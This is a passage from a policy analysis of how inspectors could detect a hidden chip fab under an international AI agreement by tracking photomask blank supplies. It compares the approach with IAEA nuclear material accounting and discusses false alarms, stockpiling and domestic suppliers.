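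Checking masks is harder politically than counting blanks, because a mask shows part of the chip's design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) argues that neutral third-party authorities and ways of sharing data without exposing secrets could help to overcome the industry's opacity. The paper is about whether chips have been tampered with, but a mask shop's customers would also object to inspectors seeing their designs. An outside body could hold the records and tell the inspectorate only whether the serial numbers matched.

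### What nuclear accounting adds

Nuclear inspectors have run accounts like these for decades, with mixed results at large plants. They compare the plutonium or uranium that should be in a plant with what they measure, call the difference "material unaccounted for", and test whether measurement error could explain it. This is the same test as comparing h with σ, but in kilograms instead of blanks. The IAEA typically accepts a false alarm rate of around 1%.

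The trouble is that at a large plant a small percentage is a lot of material. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for a planned Japanese plant at Rokkasho that would extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg, about 0.1% of the plant's yearly plutonium. Measurements were off by about 1%. With one full stocktaking a year, and the usual 95% detection and 5% false alarms, the smallest detectable loss was

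3.29 × 1% × yearly plutonium ≈ 246 kg

or more than 30 times the amount that mattered. World blank shipments are worse still. The hidden fab's share is about the same, 0.13%, but σ is 5% instead of 1%, so the smallest detectable demand is over 130 times the fab's.

Some nuclear discrepancies have been large and slow to clear up. In January 2003, Japanese government scientists said that another plant, at Tokai, had yielded 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the science ministry later cut the gap to 59 kg and blamed a computational error. Lyman says the ministry attributed 106 kg of the rest to liquid waste, 12 kg to fuel casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. He doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material,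 according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

At a fuel plant on the same site, the gap had reached about 69 kg by 1994, and most of it was thought to be powder stuck inside the equipment. The instrument for measuring that powder was off by about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors couldn't rule out the loss of 8 kg even if the explanation was right. The operator spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment to bring the gap below 10 kg.

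Blanks avoid most of this because they come in whole plates, which an inspector can count without instruments. The IAEA applies its statistical test for unaccounted material only to plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, such as powders and solutions. Unlike a missing kilogram of bulk material, which could have come from anywhere in a plant, a missing plate has a serial number and a last recorded location. Most discrepancies in a blank account would be clerical, like the error that the ministry blamed at Tokai, and an inspector could trace each one to a particular plate.

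False records are a problem for both kinds of account. The IAEA warns in its glossary that an operator can use unchecked entries, such as discards and transfers to waste, to bring the unaccounted amount to any value. A false yield figure does the same in an account of blanks. In both cases, inspectors have to examine the discards themselves.

Accounting for nuclear material also has physical evidence to back it up, which accounting for mask blanks would lack. Enrichment plants shed tiny uranium particles that inspectors can find on surfaces, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If a declared mask shop diverted blanks and its records passed inspection, nothing left on the premises would contradict them. But he notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

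### Stock bought before an agreement

All of these checks begin when the agreement does, so a state could stockpile blanks beforehand. A DUV-only fab that made one design, unchanged, would use about 107 blanks in its first year and 11 in each later year, or about 150 over five years. Those blanks would weigh around 50 kg without packaging and cost at most about $1.5 million at the old top price of $10,000 each. The state could buy them through an ordinary mask shop in the two years before signing, and no market total would show it. The resist on a coated blank deteriorates, but a mask shop could strip it and apply a fresh layer. The state could also make the masks before signing, so it wouldn't need a hidden mask shop.

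To limit this, the agreement would have to require every mask shop and fab to declare its existing blanks and masks. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with suppliers' old sales records. The comparison would be loose, because nobody kept scrapped plates before there was a reason to. Experience with AI chips, which come in fewer kinds and are worth far more, suggests how incomplete it might be. In an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving more than a fifth unassigned.

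Even a stock of blanks held for legitimate use is a risk, because a shop that makes 3,000 EUV masks a year and keeps three months' supply has about 820 blanks, enough for 37 mask sets. The notes to the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It raise a similar concern about manufacturing capacity, that a country might join, build up a chip supply chain and then withdraw. They propose restricting chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. The equivalent for blanks would be a cap on each shop's stock, but a tight cap would leave legitimate fabs vulnerable to delays at HOYA or AGC.

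### Blanks that no foreign supplier records

If the hidden fab buys from a domestic blank maker, h is zero in every foreign record, and none of the tests on trade or foreign suppliers can work. This matters mainly for China and for DUV. QYResearch's *Mask Blanks* puts domestic companies' share of the Chinese market at below 10% in 2018 and 30% in 2025, and forecasts more than 50% in 2027. These figures come from a seller of market research and cover all kinds of blanks, including display plates. QYResearch also estimates that simple chromium blanks make up about two-thirds of the market, so the domestic share of immersion-grade blanks is probably lower. But the hidden fab needs only 107 good-quality plates, which a domestic supplier might be able to make long before it could supply a whole industry.

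If China had signed the agreement, inspectors could audit its blank makers like any others. The state would then have to hide a blank plant as well as the fab, or falsify a declared plant's accounts, so more people would know the secret. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production, and both would have more potential sources if more people knew. Inspectors would have no such access in a state outside the agreement.

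No Chinese company sells EUV blanks commercially yet, so an EUV fab would have to get its blanks from a foreign supplier or from someone who had bought from one. A customer list and plate counts would be most useful for detecting this kind of fab. These methods work worst for DUV-only fabs, which have the largest demand for blanks and would be the easiest for a state to equip.

### False alarms from legitimate buyers

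Ordinary changes in the market can look like a hidden fab. A company opening its first EUV mask shop buys test plates before it delivers any masks, as the start-up fab does. HOYA expects customers may gradually start buying EUV blanks from several suppliers. If a mask shop moved 300 plates of its yearly order from AGC to HOYA, HOYA's records would show an unexplained rise larger than the start-up fab's 258. The inspectorate could avoid that false alarm by combining both suppliers' records, and could prevent most of the alarms caused by new shops by making companies register before their first purchase.

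The remaining alarms would still be mostly false if hidden fabs are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one exists in a given year. A test that detects a fab 95% of the time, and gives a false alarm in 5% of years without one, would go off in 6.8% of years, and a fab would exist in only 28% of those. Cutting false alarms to 1% while keeping the same detection rate raises this to 66%, but requires a z of about 4. An alarm from the test on world totals would raise the probability of a fab only from 2% to 2.1%.

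Testing each buyer separately produces more false alarms. With 30 mask shops and a 5% false-alarm rate, the inspectorate would have one or two a year. Lyman thinks nuclear inspectors have been too reluctant to accept more false alarms in return for catching more diversions, and points out that travellers put up with some at airport security. The case for accepting them is stronger for blanks, because a legitimate shop can answer a question about 35 plates by showing them, whereas the Tokai fuel plant had to shut down.

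A check on blank shipments would have to produce a result quickly, because a hidden fab could have its first chips packaged about eight months after it started printing wafers. By comparison, European inspectors took about two years to accept the operator's explanation after they found an unacceptable amount of plutonium unaccounted for at the Cadarache plant in France in 2002.
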